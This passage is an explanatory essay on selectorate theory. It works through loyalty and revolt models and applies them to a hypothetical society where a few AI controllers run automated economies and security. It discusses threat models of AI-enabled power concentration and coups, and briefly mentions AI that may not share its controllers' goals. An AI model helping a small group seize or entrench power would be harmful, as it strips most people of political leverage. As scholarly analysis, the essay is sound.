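# Selectorate theory when most residents fall outside the selectorate

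## The four groups in selectorate theory, and what being outside means

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about why rulers govern as they do. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and it derives most of their policies from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay and the number of people who could replace those supporters. Ideology, personality and what a country calls its form of government play little part in the theory. A king, a party secretary and an elected president all have to stop too many of the people they depend on from going over to a rival.

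The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory from the late 1990s. They published early versions in journals and the full statement in *The Logic of Political Survival* in 2003. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* in 2011. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) traces the older idea of a selectorate to Susan Shirk's 1993 study of economic reform in China, where the preferences of the selectorate's members mattered a great deal. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues dropped that part. In their basic model, everyone in the selectorate has the same preferences, and only the number of members matters.

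### Who is in which group

The theory divides a society into nested groups. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) defines them roughly as follows.

- Residents (N): everyone who lives in the society.
- Selectorate (S): the residents who have a real say in choosing the leader and some prospect of joining the leader's winning coalition.
- Winning coalition (W): the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power.
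- Leader (L): the person or small group in office.

Selectorate theory has no letter for residents outside the selectorate. The literature calls them the disenfranchised, and a shorter word is outsiders. The popular version of the theory doesn't even have a group for people with no voice in choosing the leader. Farnam Street (2017) summarises its three groups as "interchangeables", who have at least a small voice in the choice, "influentials", who actually choose, and "essentials", whose support the leader cannot do without.

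Qualifications for the selectorate vary from place to place. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, list family origin, special skills, wealth, sex and age among the usual criteria. According to *The Logic of Political Survival*, membership raises a person's chance of joining a winning coalition above zero, and in democracies to as much as 50 percent.

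A mass democracy has a large selectorate and a large coalition. In the United States, the selectorate is everyone with the right to vote. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) use the 1992 election as an example in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. They describe Bill Clinton's winning coalition as the roughly 43 percent of voters who chose him or, on a stricter count, only as many of them as he needed to pass George Bush's 38 percent. Children and most resident foreigners are outsiders, and nearly everyone else belongs to the selectorate.

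A one-party state with universal but rigged voting also has a large selectorate, but its coalition is tiny. The same article places the Soviet Union in this category. Almost any Soviet citizen had some chance, however small, of rising to political prominence, so the ruling elite could easily replace disloyal supporters. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal adult suffrage, but Saddam relied on the Republican Guard and a circle of relatives to stay in power.

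In a military junta, the selectorate and the winning coalition are both small. Membership depends on rank, so the selectorate might be a few hundred senior officers and the coalition a few dozen of them. Many monarchies are similar. By the four authors' count, 197 barons and the pope made up England's selectorate when Richard I died in 1199. Everyone else in the country was an outsider, and this arrangement matters most for what follows.

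The boundaries between the groups are less clear in practice than in theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, casts doubt on the usefulness of its two central concepts in autocracies that have no formal rules for replacing a leader, or have rules that nobody follows. Soviet citizens, for example, belonged to the selectorate mainly because they could in principle rise through the party, rather than because they could vote. If a state held rigged elections and also closed every route to power, its voters would be outside the selectorate even though they could cast ballots.

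### Who gets what

Leaders reward people with private and public goods. Private goods go only to members of the winning coalition. The 2001 article lists protection from the law, business advantages, jobs for relatives and licence to take bribes as examples. Public goods benefit every resident, and the article's examples include national security, property rights, the rule of law, public health and education. Most policies mix the two. A defence contract protects the whole country and also enriches the contractor, who may be the leader's friend.

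The size of the coalition influences whether a leader provides private or public goods. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) explain why with an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader has $1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would give every person in society a benefit worth $20. If the leader needs ten supporters, each could instead receive $100 in cash, which they would prefer. If the leader needs a hundred, each would receive only $10, so they would prefer the public good. The preference switches at fifty supporters, where each one's share of the cash is also $20.

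In the same example, an outsider gets nothing when the coalition has ten supporters and $20 from the public good when it has a hundred, though nobody set out to help outsiders. In a society of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a leader with ten supporters would not buy it, because the other 999,990 people who would benefit do not affect whether the leader survives.

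Hanson and Gallagher think the theory puts too much weight on group size. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under dictators with narrow coalitions, and they argue that the preferences of the people inside those coalitions explain why. They also object to counting free speech and free assembly as public goods alongside schools and clinics, because this assumes that no government would build schools while banning public meetings. Both objections seem fair, and they imply that a small ruling group may treat outsiders well, but that this depends on what its members happen to want.

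In the model, selectorate members who are not in the current coalition receive only public goods, as outsiders do. Unlike outsiders, they have a chance of joining a future coalition, because a challenger (a rival who tries to replace the leader under the existing rules) can recruit only from the selectorate.

Outsiders may still have other kinds of leverage. In the 2003 model, as Gallagher and Hanson point out, outsiders matter only because they can work less when taxes get too high, which costs the leader revenue. The 2008 version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adds the possibility that residents rebel. So a ruler who ignores outsiders in the contest for office may still have to consider them as taxpayers or potential rebels.

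### A society run by AI controllers

Suppose that in some future society AI systems do the work and provide the security, so that farms, factories, offices, the police and the army all run without most residents. A limited number of people, the AI controllers, can direct these systems. They make up the whole selectorate, and the leader needs support only from some of them. All other residents are outsiders. The controllers may disagree, and a group of them that competes with another group for the leadership is a faction.

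This setup removes both levers just described. Government revenue no longer depends on residents' labour, so all of it becomes what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call free resources, their term for income such as oil rents and foreign aid. An uprising has no realistic chance against automated security forces. Outsiders then have nothing a ruler needs and no way to hurt one, so anything that brings them back into politics has to come from competition among the controllers.

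No society exists in which most residents are outside the selectorate and the state can do without their labour and obedience. Citizens of democracies are in the selectorate, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. Oil states come closest in how they raise revenue, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which discusses them, adds that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Several writers take the hypothetical case seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator whose AI systems perform the key functions of the state. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) asks what becomes of the vote once elites no longer need mass armies or educated workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a severe version as a tail risk,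 meaning an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

A real society would probably leave some residents with a little leverage, for example as technicians or as owners of land the controllers wanted. The hypothetical deliberately leaves this out so that we can see whether rivalry at the top would be enough on its own.

### Three things a faction could offer

If a faction of controllers did want outsiders on its side, "bringing them back in" could mean three different things, and the theory predicts different and partly opposite consequences for each. As an illustration, an invented society has a million residents and a hundred AI controllers, and its leader needs the support of twenty of those controllers.

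| What outsiders get | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | A selectorate member's chance of a place in a new leader's coalition (W/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits without a say | 100 | 20 | 1 in 5 |
| A say without being needed | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Being needed | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 2 |

The faction promises outsiders an income, free medical care or cleaner air, but no say in choosing the leader. These benefits could transform people's lives, but the faction could withdraw them at any time because the recipients cannot punish anyone for doing so. Insiders face a version of this problem in the 2002 model, where a challenger's promises are not binding after the challenger takes office. Outsiders would be in an even weaker position. The offer also does not fit neatly into the theory's two categories of goods, public and private. A clinic open to all is a public good,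 but a payment reserved for outsiders is neither public nor private as the theory defines those terms, since private goods go only to coalition members.

In this case the faction enlarges the selectorate. Every resident gets a vote and a theoretical chance of joining the coalition, but the leader still needs only twenty supporters. In the model, this leaves outsiders worse off. Before the change, a supporter who defected had a one in five chance of a place in the next leader's lasting coalition. Now the chance is one in 50,000, so supporters are more loyal and the leader can spend less to keep them. Total spending falls, including spending on public goods. The 2002 article therefore concludes that leaders "most prefer autocratic regimes with universal suffrage", with the elections rigged.

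The newcomers gain a one in 50,000 chance of private goods, but in this model the sitting leader beats every challenger, so the draw never takes place. A vote might have benefits the model leaves out, such as a lawful occasion to organise. Still, the prediction is a useful warning that a ruler could give everyone the vote for reasons unrelated to sharing power. The leader's existing supporters would have reason to object, because a larger selectorate makes them easier to replace.

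This time the faction changes the rules so that a leader needs the support of about half of all residents. This enlarges the coalition, and outsiders should want this offer. The leader can no longer buy loyalty with private favours, because half a million people would have to share them, and so turns to public goods. Leaders resist this change because they must spend more of the available revenue to stay in office and can keep less of it.

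A larger coalition can help outsiders even if they never join the selectorate. If the rules came to require the support of fifty of the hundred controllers instead of twenty, the rest of the population would have no more say than before, but the model predicts that they would receive more public goods because the leader would have to satisfy more people. Admitting them to the selectorate without enlarging the coalition would work against them.

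You can't tell from the law on voting which of these offers people have received. India holds free and competitive elections, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, writing in 2001, scored it at or above 0.90 on their index of democracy in most years, but only 0.75 on their index of coalition size. They argue that in many constituencies a local patron could deliver a whole bloc of votes, so a prime minister's party had to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. They say the same of Boss Tweed's New York and of Mexico under the long-ruling PRI. A faction of AI controllers could likewise write a constitution that requires a leader to win half a million votes. If a few dozen people could reliably deliver those votes, the leader would still need only their support.

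## How a leader keeps a winning coalition loyal

In the invented society, the leader needs twenty of the hundred AI controllers. Any of the twenty might defect to a rival, so the leader must give each of them at least as much as the rival could credibly offer. That amount can be surprisingly low. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith derive it in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (online 2008, print 2009), and they use the same game to show when people outside the coalition can force a leader to take notice of them.

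### The order of play

The leader, the challenger and a revolutionary all want to rule. The revolutionary wants to throw out the existing rules and promises a more democratic system, sincerely or not. The following moves repeat every period, indefinitely.

1. All three make offers. The leader names W supporters and proposes an amount of public goods for everyone and of private goods for each supporter. The challenger does the same, and at least one of his W supporters must come from the leader's coalition. The revolutionary makes an offer to half of all residents, leaving out the leader's current supporters.
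2. The selectorate chooses between the leader and the challenger. If even one member of the leader's coalition goes over, the leader falls.
3. If the leader survives, the residents whom the revolutionary has courted decide whether to rebel. Rebelling costs each of them an amount k, win or lose. If the rebellion succeeds, the revolutionary takes office and the rules change.
4. Whoever is now in charge carries out the promised policy, and residents work and pay tax. A new leader also finds out which members of the selectorate he or she likes and trusts most.

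Outsiders take part only in the last two moves.

Every offer has to fit the budget:

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is revenue. R stands for free resources, such as oil rents. Each of the N residents produces an amount f(g), and the government taxes a share t of it. Output rises with public goods, g, because healthy, educated and mobile people produce more, but each extra unit of public goods adds less than the one before. On the right side, p is the price of a unit of public goods, and W·z is the cost of giving an amount z of private goods to each of W supporters. The leader keeps whatever is left over. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use this surplus to measure how safe the leader is, since a leader with money in reserve can pay to defuse threats.

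Public goods partly pay for themselves under this budget by raising taxable output. The paper illustrates the game with 10,000 residents, a tax rate of one half, R = 1,000, p = 200 and output per resident equal to the square root of g. With these values, a leader who had nobody to please would still supply about 156 units of public goods, because that amount maximizes tax receipts minus the cost of the goods. The leader loses this motive if revenue no longer depends on residents' labour.

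### What it costs to keep a supporter

A challenger can promise defectors more today than the leader pays them, because he can offer to spend the whole budget on the people who bring him to power and keep nothing for himself. But he can't credibly promise to keep them in his coalition. Once in office, he will discover whom he prefers, and will build a lasting coalition from the W people he likes best. These preferences, called affinities, might rest on a shared home town, religion or school. Nobody knows beforehand who the W people will be, so each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a place. The current leader has already chosen his lasting coalition, so its members can expect private goods for as long as he stays in power.

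To compare the two options, let v(g) be the value of the public goods to one person and u(z) the value of the private goods. A discount factor, δ, measures how much a reward next period is worth compared with the same reward today. A supporter who stays receives v(g) + u(z) in every period. One who defects receives the challenger's best offer, v(ĝ) + u(ẑ), for a single period, and after that the usual public goods and a W/S chance of the usual private goods. Later public goods are the same in both cases, since the new leader would face the same pressures and settle on the same policy, so they drop out. The leader survives if

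v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)]·(1 − W/S)·u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The third term on the left is the value of the private goods that a defector can expect to lose. The larger the selectorate is compared with the coalition, the larger this term is and the less the leader has to spend now. In equilibrium the leader spends just enough to satisfy the condition. The challenger never wins, but his best offer determines how much the leader must spend.

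An example with private goods only shows how strong the effect is. Revenue is 100, the leader needs ten supporters, and each unit of private goods is worth as much as the last. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payment of 1 in every period is worth 10 altogether. The challenger can offer ten people 10 each, once. A supporter who stays has a stream worth 10z, while one who defects gets 10 at once and a 10/S chance of later payments worth 9z. The smallest payment that keeps a supporter is

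z = (100/W)·(1 − δ)·S/(S − δW)

| Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Payment to each supporter | Total paid | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | certain | 10.00 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 1.82 | 18.2 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 89.9 |

When the selectorate has only ten members, any new leader needs all of them, so a defector risks nothing and the incumbent must match the challenger's offer in full. If ten more people join the selectorate, the incumbent can keep more than four fifths of the revenue, even though the newcomers never receive anything.

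Nearly all of the saving comes from that first addition. The total paid to supporters can never fall below 10, because the challenger's one-off windfall always tempts them somewhat. In the society with a hundred controllers, twenty of whom the leader needs, the same revenue and discount factor give a total of 12.2. Extending the vote to all million residents would lower it to 10.0. The leader would gain about 2 percent of revenue, while each supporter would lose about 18 percent of their income. So a leader has a motive to hand out votes that change nothing else, but the motive is weak when the selectorate is already several times the size of the coalition, and the supporters have a much stronger motive to object.

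Patient supporters also cost less to keep loyal. If the discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, ten supporters out of a selectorate of a hundred would cost 52.6 instead of 11.0, because they would care more about the challenger's windfall and less about losing their place in the coalition. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues noted in 2002, this contrasts with much of the literature on cooperation, where patience usually helps.

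The result for a selectorate of ten depends on the rule for removing a leader. In the 2008 game, a single defection removes the leader. In the 2002 model, the challenger must also assemble W supporters. When W is more than about half of the selectorate, the leader can survive under the 2002 rule by keeping just enough people loyal that the challenger can't reach W, and the usual effects of W and S reverse. If all ten members had to agree on a successor, one loyal member could block any change, and with the numbers above the leader would have to give that member about 1.1. AI controllers who wrote a near-unanimity rule to protect themselves from each other could end up with a leader who was almost free to ignore them.

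The W/S chance seems to be the least realistic part of the model for a society with organised factions. It assumes that nobody can guess whom the challenger would favour, but rivals who have worked with the same allies for years are easy to predict. A defector from the leader's side would probably expect to rank behind those allies and to have less than a W/S chance of staying in the new coalition. The leader could then pay even less than the formula gives. But if a challenger could guarantee defectors a permanent place, the leader in the example would have to pay out the full 100 again, whatever the size of the selectorate.

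### Why new leaders pay more

In the 2008 game, a new leader learns everyone's true place in a single period. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, published online in 2025) makes the learning gradual. Leaders assure all their supporters of their trust until they replace them, and supporters say whatever they think the leader wants to hear, so learning takes time. In each period, the leader recognises some of the supporters he or she dislikes and replaces them.

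Suppose a leader initially likes half of the coalition, and each period identifies and replaces one in five of the rest. A supporter's risk of losing their place is then 10 percent at first, about 5 percent for those still there after five periods, and about 2 percent after ten. Supporters who have lasted that long can expect to stay, so membership is worth more to them and they are harder to tempt away. The leader can cut their rewards and still be safer than before. This version of the model also includes random shocks to a leader's popularity, so leaders sometimes fall.

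Fidel Castro's first cabinet had 21 ministers. Two had left by the end of 1959, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. If rewards are highest while supporters still fear this kind of reshuffle, a faction of AI controllers that took power would be most generous in its first years, and any promise it made then would be a poor guide to how it would act later.

### When residents would rebel

A leader who has satisfied the coalition may still face a revolt. Let ρ(g) be the chance that a rebellion succeeds. It rises with public goods because some of them, such as free speech, a free press and the right to assemble, help people to organise. Residents stay at home if

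ρ(g)·[v(ĝ_D) + u(ẑ_D) + Δ − v(g)/(1 − δ)] ≤ k

The bracket is a resident's gain from a successful revolution. The first two terms are the public and private goods that the revolutionary offers for the current period, and Δ is the value of living under the new rules afterwards. The resident subtracts from these the value of continuing to receive the present public goods. The expected gain is this gain times the chance of success, and the residents rebel only if it exceeds the cost, k.

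Extra public goods make a revolution more likely to succeed but give residents less reason to want one. In the paper's example, the cost of revolution, k, is 7, the discount factor is 0.5, and a successful revolution is worth about 50 to each resident. With 233 units of public goods, a resident who revolts has a 35 percent chance of gaining about 20, and with 465 units, a 96 percent chance of gaining a little over 7. The expected gain roughly equals the cost at both levels and exceeds it between them. At 350 units, for instance, a resident has a 79 percent chance of gaining about 13.

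A leader who worried only about the coalition would supply more public goods as W rose, and would be in this dangerous range when W was between 39 and 662. To avoid a revolt, the leader can either cut public goods to 233 units, which makes a revolt too hard to organise, or raise them to 465, which leaves residents too little to gain from one.

| Supporters needed (W) | Would residents rebel if the leader did nothing? | Leader's response |
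|---|---|---|
| Below 39 | No, because they would probably fail | None |
| 39 to 494 | Yes | Cut public goods to 233 |
| 494 to 662 | Yes | Expand public goods to 465 |
| Above 662 | No, because they have too little to gain | None |

The switch at 494 comes from the cost of compensating supporters. They use public goods too, so when the leader cuts these, each supporter needs more private goods to stay loyal. In the model, at W = 494, the leader spends about 19,600 on private goods after a cut but only about 4,700 after an expansion. The expansion itself is expensive, though, so the leader keeps roughly 11,100 either way. With fewer supporters to compensate, cutting is cheaper. Coalition members are worse off after a cut despite their larger private rewards, so the leader doesn't cut public goods for their benefit.

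The model has only one kind of public good, so a leader in it can't close newspapers while keeping clinics open. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish coordination goods, such as a free press, transparency and easy communication, from other public goods. A leader who fears revolt will especially want to suppress coordination goods. But people who can't communicate or travel freely produce less, and the damage to the economy matters to leaders who depend on taxes.

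Leaders with free resources, such as oil or aid, can cut public goods to prevent a revolt. In the 2008 model, these resources also give residents of a small-coalition state more reason to rebel, since they see little of the money now and would see much more under a democratic government. The leader then has to cut public goods further to keep them from rebelling. In most of the simulations, free resources widened the range of coalition sizes at which revolt was a threat and made cutting public goods the more likely response. The cross-country data broadly agree.

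The condition for revolt probably makes revolt too easy. It treats residents as if they made one joint decision, but a real resident might stay at home and hope that others take the risk. Much of the research on revolutions concerns this problem, and it suggests that leaders can often prevent revolt with fewer public goods than the model requires. The formula also makes the chance of success depend only on how well residents can organise, and leaves out the strength of the police and the army.

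### What each group wants

The model also implies that the leader, the coalition and everyone else would each prefer different institutions. The table shows the paper's illustration at three coalition sizes, ignoring the threat of revolt. The figures come from solving the model with the paper's parameters, which are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

| Supporters needed (W) | Public goods | Leader keeps | Welfare of a coalition member | Welfare of everyone else |
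|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 194 | 23,800 | 42.3 | 13.9 |
| 377 | 408 | 14,100 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| 5,000 | 611 | 1,200 | 25.2 | 24.7 |

Leaders want a small coalition, and they want a large selectorate to keep it loyal. A leader who needs ten supporters keeps about twenty times as much as one who needs half the population.

People outside the coalition want it to be large because they receive only public goods. All 10,000 residents in the illustration belong to the selectorate, but people outside the selectorate would have the same interest. For any given coalition size, they would also prefer a smaller selectorate.

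A larger coalition hurts existing members because more people share the private goods. But it also forces the leader to spend more to keep them loyal, because a defector has a better chance of a place under the next leader and less to lose without one. The loss from sharing is the stronger effect at first. In the illustration, a member's welfare falls until the coalition's size, W, reaches 377, and then rises.

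The rise is very slow, however. A member's welfare is 42.3 in a coalition of ten and 25.2 in a coalition of half the population. With these parameters, members of any coalition smaller than about 125 would lose even from a jump to majority rule, so they would have no reason to push for democracy unless they expected to lose their places anyway. Members of a coalition of 377 or more would gain slightly from any further enlargement.

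Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply this curve to the history of monarchies. A king and a small court both want the court to stay small. If it grows past the turning point, the courtiers' private rewards are already thin, and they do better by pressing for a still larger coalition that will make the king work harder for them, while the king still wants a small one. On this account, members of the ruling group press for power to be shared, but only after the group has become fairly large for some other reason.

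Below the turning point, coalition members would gain from a purge that spared them. But they don't know whom the leader would remove, and they would lose far more by being thrown out than they would gain by staying in a smaller coalition. A supporter who sees a purge coming should therefore defect first, so a leader has to carry it out by surprise. Saddam Hussein did this in July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq. At a meeting of the country's leading officials, he announced the discovery of a plot, probably an invented one, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one at a time. Guards escorted them out, and the regime later executed 22 of them. The remaining officials began to cheer once they realised they had survived.

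When a coalition is near the size that rewards its members least, they could benefit from making it either larger or smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, therefore expect mid-sized coalitions to be short-lived. *Coups* (2025), which also extends selectorate theory, lists a coalition near this size as one of three conditions that make a coup likely.

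Leaders sometimes choose to enlarge the coalition, for example when residents could plausibly overthrow the government. A leader may have expanded public goods to calm the population, but a small coalition still expects private rewards. Enlarging the coalition brings the two groups' demands closer together, because a larger coalition also prefers public goods. In the 2008 model, the leader, the coalition and everyone else can all gain from democratising under this threat.

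Illness is another reason for a leader to enlarge the coalition. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) extended the theory to include shocks to the economy and to a leader's health. Supporters are loyal because they expect the leader to keep paying them, and a leader who seems to be dying can't offer that. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) predict that such a leader will enlarge the coalition to find new support, since a successor will bear most of the burden. This motive doesn't depend on revolt, so it could operate among AI controllers. But it gives the leader no particular reason to look outside the selectorate. A sick leader who depended on twenty controllers could turn to another twenty for support and still leave the other residents without a vote.

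## What the model predicts when residents neither produce nor threaten

Ordinary residents influence the leader in two ways in the 2008 model. They pay tax, which appears in the budget as N·t·f(g), and they can rebel, with a chance ρ(g) of success. In a society run by AI controllers, both quantities are zero. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith don't consider this case, so the results below are derived from their model and are not their findings. The figures use their invented parameters.

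### What remains of the equations

The budget constraint simplifies to R ≥ p·g + W·z, where R now includes everything the AI systems earn for the government. The condition for avoiding a revolt becomes 0 ≤ k. Rebelling always involves some loss, so this condition holds whatever the leader does, and only the coalition still constrains the leader.

The rule for choosing public goods changes too. When residents work, a leader who wants to keep the coalition loyal as cheaply as possible sets

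v′(g) = [(p − N·t·f′(g))/W]·u′(z)

Here v′(g) is the value to a supporter of one more unit of public goods, and u′(z) is the value of one more unit of private goods. The term N·t·f′(g) is the extra tax that comes in when better schools or roads make people more productive. It works like a discount on the price, p. Without workers, the discount disappears:

v′(g) = (p/W)·u′(z)

The money for one unit of public goods could instead give each of the W supporters p/W in private goods. The leader buys public goods up to the point where a supporter would be equally happy with either. The benefit to outsiders doesn't affect the leader's choices, and neither does their number, because N no longer appears in any equation.

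In the paper's example, the value of a good is the square root of its amount. Public goods then make up W/(W + p) of the leader's spending on goods, where W is the number of supporters and p is the price of public goods. At a price of 200, that share is just under 5 percent with ten supporters and 96 percent with 5,000.

The table compares the two economies, with AI revenue set at 32,250 so that the leader is equally rich in both. This is the original 1,000 of free resources plus the 31,250 in taxes that would remain after paying for 156 units of public goods, which even a leader with nobody to please would supply.

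| Supporters needed (W) | Public goods if residents work | Public goods if AI does the work | Welfare outside the coalition if residents work | Welfare outside the coalition if AI does the work | Leader keeps, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 194 | 2 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 23,800 |
| 377 | 408 | 59 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 14,100 |
| 5,000 | 611 | 149 | 24.7 | 12.2 | 1,200 |

With these functions, the contest between leader and challenger comes out as before, so supporters get the same private goods and the leader keeps the same surplus. But everyone loses the public goods, worth 12.5 to each person, that the leader used to supply to raise tax receipts. People outside the coalition lose nine tenths of what they had if the leader has ten supporters, and about half if the leader has 5,000. The true loss would be larger, because the model leaves out wages.

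AI might make a government much richer, and public goods in the zero-labour model rise in proportion to revenue. A leader with 5,000 supporters would supply as much as before once revenue had grown about fourfold, and a leader with ten supporters once it had grown 96-fold. If the economy grew enough, outsiders could therefore end up better off than today's citizens even under a leader who ignored them. But they could not defend that standard of living if the coalition's tastes changed.

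### Which benefits would still reach outsiders

Controllers can't keep some public goods to themselves. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give national defence and environmental protection as examples of goods that benefit everyone. Controllers who protected themselves from foreign missiles or epidemics would probably protect their neighbours too. Published knowledge would also spread easily, since controllers would lose almost nothing by letting outsiders read the recipe for a drug.

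Much of what the theory counts as a public good can be withheld from some residents. A clinic can turn patients away, a school can refuse pupils, and a court can decline to hear a case. While residents work, a leader who excludes them loses revenue. Once they no longer work, that loss disappears, and a clinic for the coalition is cheaper than one for everyone. The model does not capture this because it gives public goods a fixed price, p, however many people use them. If each extra patient costs money, outsiders become an expense, and the leader has a reason to turn the clinic into a private good. Even clean air is partly local, since controllers who lived in a few districts could clean the air there and leave the rest polluted.

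Governments already substitute targeted benefits for general ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's work on African marketing boards, which bought farmers' entire crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but governments kept it low and offered cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation instead, because they could choose who received them.

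The same four authors describe leaders with small coalitions as "reverse Robin Hoods", who tax the population heavily to reward a few. Outsiders who earn nothing would escape this because they have no income to tax. But they might still own land, water or minerals that the controllers wanted, and the model gives a leader no reason to leave these alone.

### Why oil states are a poor guide

An oil state raises revenue in much the same way as a state run by AI, but its ruler still has to fear revolt. In the model, that fear explains most of the damage oil does to public freedoms.

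AI revenue, like oil revenue, would give residents more to gain from a revolution. In the zero-labour example with ten supporters, a successful revolution would be worth about 23 to each resident, or about 71 if AI made the government ten times richer. People might well be angrier than in any oil state, but the leader could ignore them because they would have no chance of success, so their expected gain from revolting would be zero.

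Removing the threat of revolt could even help outsiders. If revenue grew a hundredfold and the leader still needed only ten supporters, the leader would supply about 202 units of public goods with revolt impossible. If residents had the chance of success that the paper assumes, the leader would supply only about 60, to stop them organising. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that free resources have no effect on a free press, free assembly or the size of the coalition when a government faces no credible threat of revolution. They also note that health measures depended on free resources much less strongly than these freedoms did. A leader who faced no threat of revolt might therefore tolerate newspapers and protest marches that an oil ruler would ban, because they could achieve nothing.

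The same leader would also have no reason to spend money on preventing unrest. Some oil rulers spend heavily on subsidies and public jobs. If they do this to prevent unrest, they would stop when the danger passed, so the spending isn't evidence that rulers whose income doesn't depend on residents will look after them anyway.

### Could outsiders replace the controllers?

The W/S chance in the loyalty condition assumes that a new leader could use anyone in the selectorate. A vote alone doesn't qualify a farmer to replace someone who commands a fleet of armed drones. If outsiders could never replace a controller, supporters would have nothing to fear from them, and the leader would gain nothing by admitting them to the selectorate.

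Control of the AI systems might depend on a permission, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a place on the list of people whose orders the systems obey. Because the systems do the skilled work, a new holder would need little training, and whoever manages the list could give the permission to almost anyone. In that case outsiders already threaten the supporters' positions, whether or not they can vote, because a leader could point to a million of them as possible replacements.

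How much a leader saves by widening the pool depends on how quickly a new ruler can drop people. In the repeated game, where defectors first collect one period of generous pay, widening the pool from a hundred to a million saves only about 2 percent of revenue. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, present a one-period version in which the new leader settles on a final coalition before paying anyone. Each supporter costs R/S, the revenue divided by the size of the pool, so twenty supporters cost 20 percent of revenue with a pool of a hundred and 0.002 percent with a pool of a million. Revoking a password takes seconds, so the one-period version may describe control by permission better. If so, the leader's motive to widen the pool would be much stronger than the repeated game implies.

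Supporters in this position are hardly essential, though. A leader who can revoke permissions at will needs only the people who could block a revocation, so the real winning coalition shrinks to whoever guards the list. Controllers who understood this would insist on a safeguard, such as a rule that nobody can remove a name unless several others agree.

Each controller might instead own separate chips, data centres or weapons. A medieval baron had his own land and armed men, and a king who wanted to replace him might have to fight him to get them. A controller with a private data centre and drones to defend it would be in a similar position. Giving outsiders the vote wouldn't enlarge the pool of supporters from which a new leader could choose, because outsiders would have no data centres to contribute. Even with a million people on the electoral roll, a supporter's chance of a place in the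 next leader's coalition would still be about one in five.

Ownership may also protect controllers from the AI systems themselves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI. In the model, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain has leverage that the rest of the population lacks. This elite stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI doesn't share its goals, until the AI can nearly do without it.

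Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, considers full automation, in which firms employ nobody and the owners of capital receive all the income. If AI is expensive to develop, Boix expects a small number of very rich owners. But AI might also make machines so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop. Residents would then have something to offer a faction, and the society would no longer fit the hypothetical. They would have to physically control the machines rather than just hold shares in them, since the people who run the machines could cancel the shares.

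Today's arrangements mix the two kinds of control. A few companies own most of the large data centres, while the engineers who operate them hold credentials that the companies can withdraw. The engineers are much easier to replace than the owners.

### Who would agree to a larger coalition?

Coalition members would resist any change that made them replaceable, and most small coalitions would also resist growing. In the zero-labour example, each member's welfare is 29.8 in a coalition of ten and 12.7 in a coalition of 5,000. The gap of about 17 is the same as when residents worked, but it is now more than half of the welfare of a member of the smaller coalition. Automation therefore gives a small ruling group no new reason to share power, and its members would lose a larger share of their welfare by doing so.

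In the invented society, the eighty controllers outside the coalition would have good reason to demand that a leader win over fifty controllers instead of twenty, which would also help the residents who are not controllers. But these eighty would lose from a larger selectorate, so in this model they would have no reason to demand votes for those residents.

Only members of the selectorate can bring the leader down, so a challenger who needs allies gains little by promising money to outsiders, however many there are. Any money set aside for outsiders also reduces the offer to members. With revenue of 100 and twenty supporters to win, a challenger can offer each supporter 5. Setting aside 20 for outsiders lowers that offer to 4, which costs the leader less to match. Promising outsiders the vote costs no money, but members would learn from it that the challenger means to make them easier to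 replace.

*Guarding the Guardians* explains why rulers might want more partners. Sharing power gives more people a stake in the existing arrangement. Because they will defend it, investors and others can believe the rulers' promises. In that model, the number of defenders matters, not their skills or roles. Automated security would reverse this, because a million people willing to defend a constitution would add little to its protection if a dozen others commanded the drones.

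### Why rulers share power only with people who could rebel

Suppose a faction promised outsiders a permanent share of the AI economy. It would have to keep paying after it had won, when the recipients could no longer do anything for it. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, study this problem for dictators and their allies. No court can enforce a dictator's promises, so the allies can punish a broken promise only by rebelling in favour of someone else.

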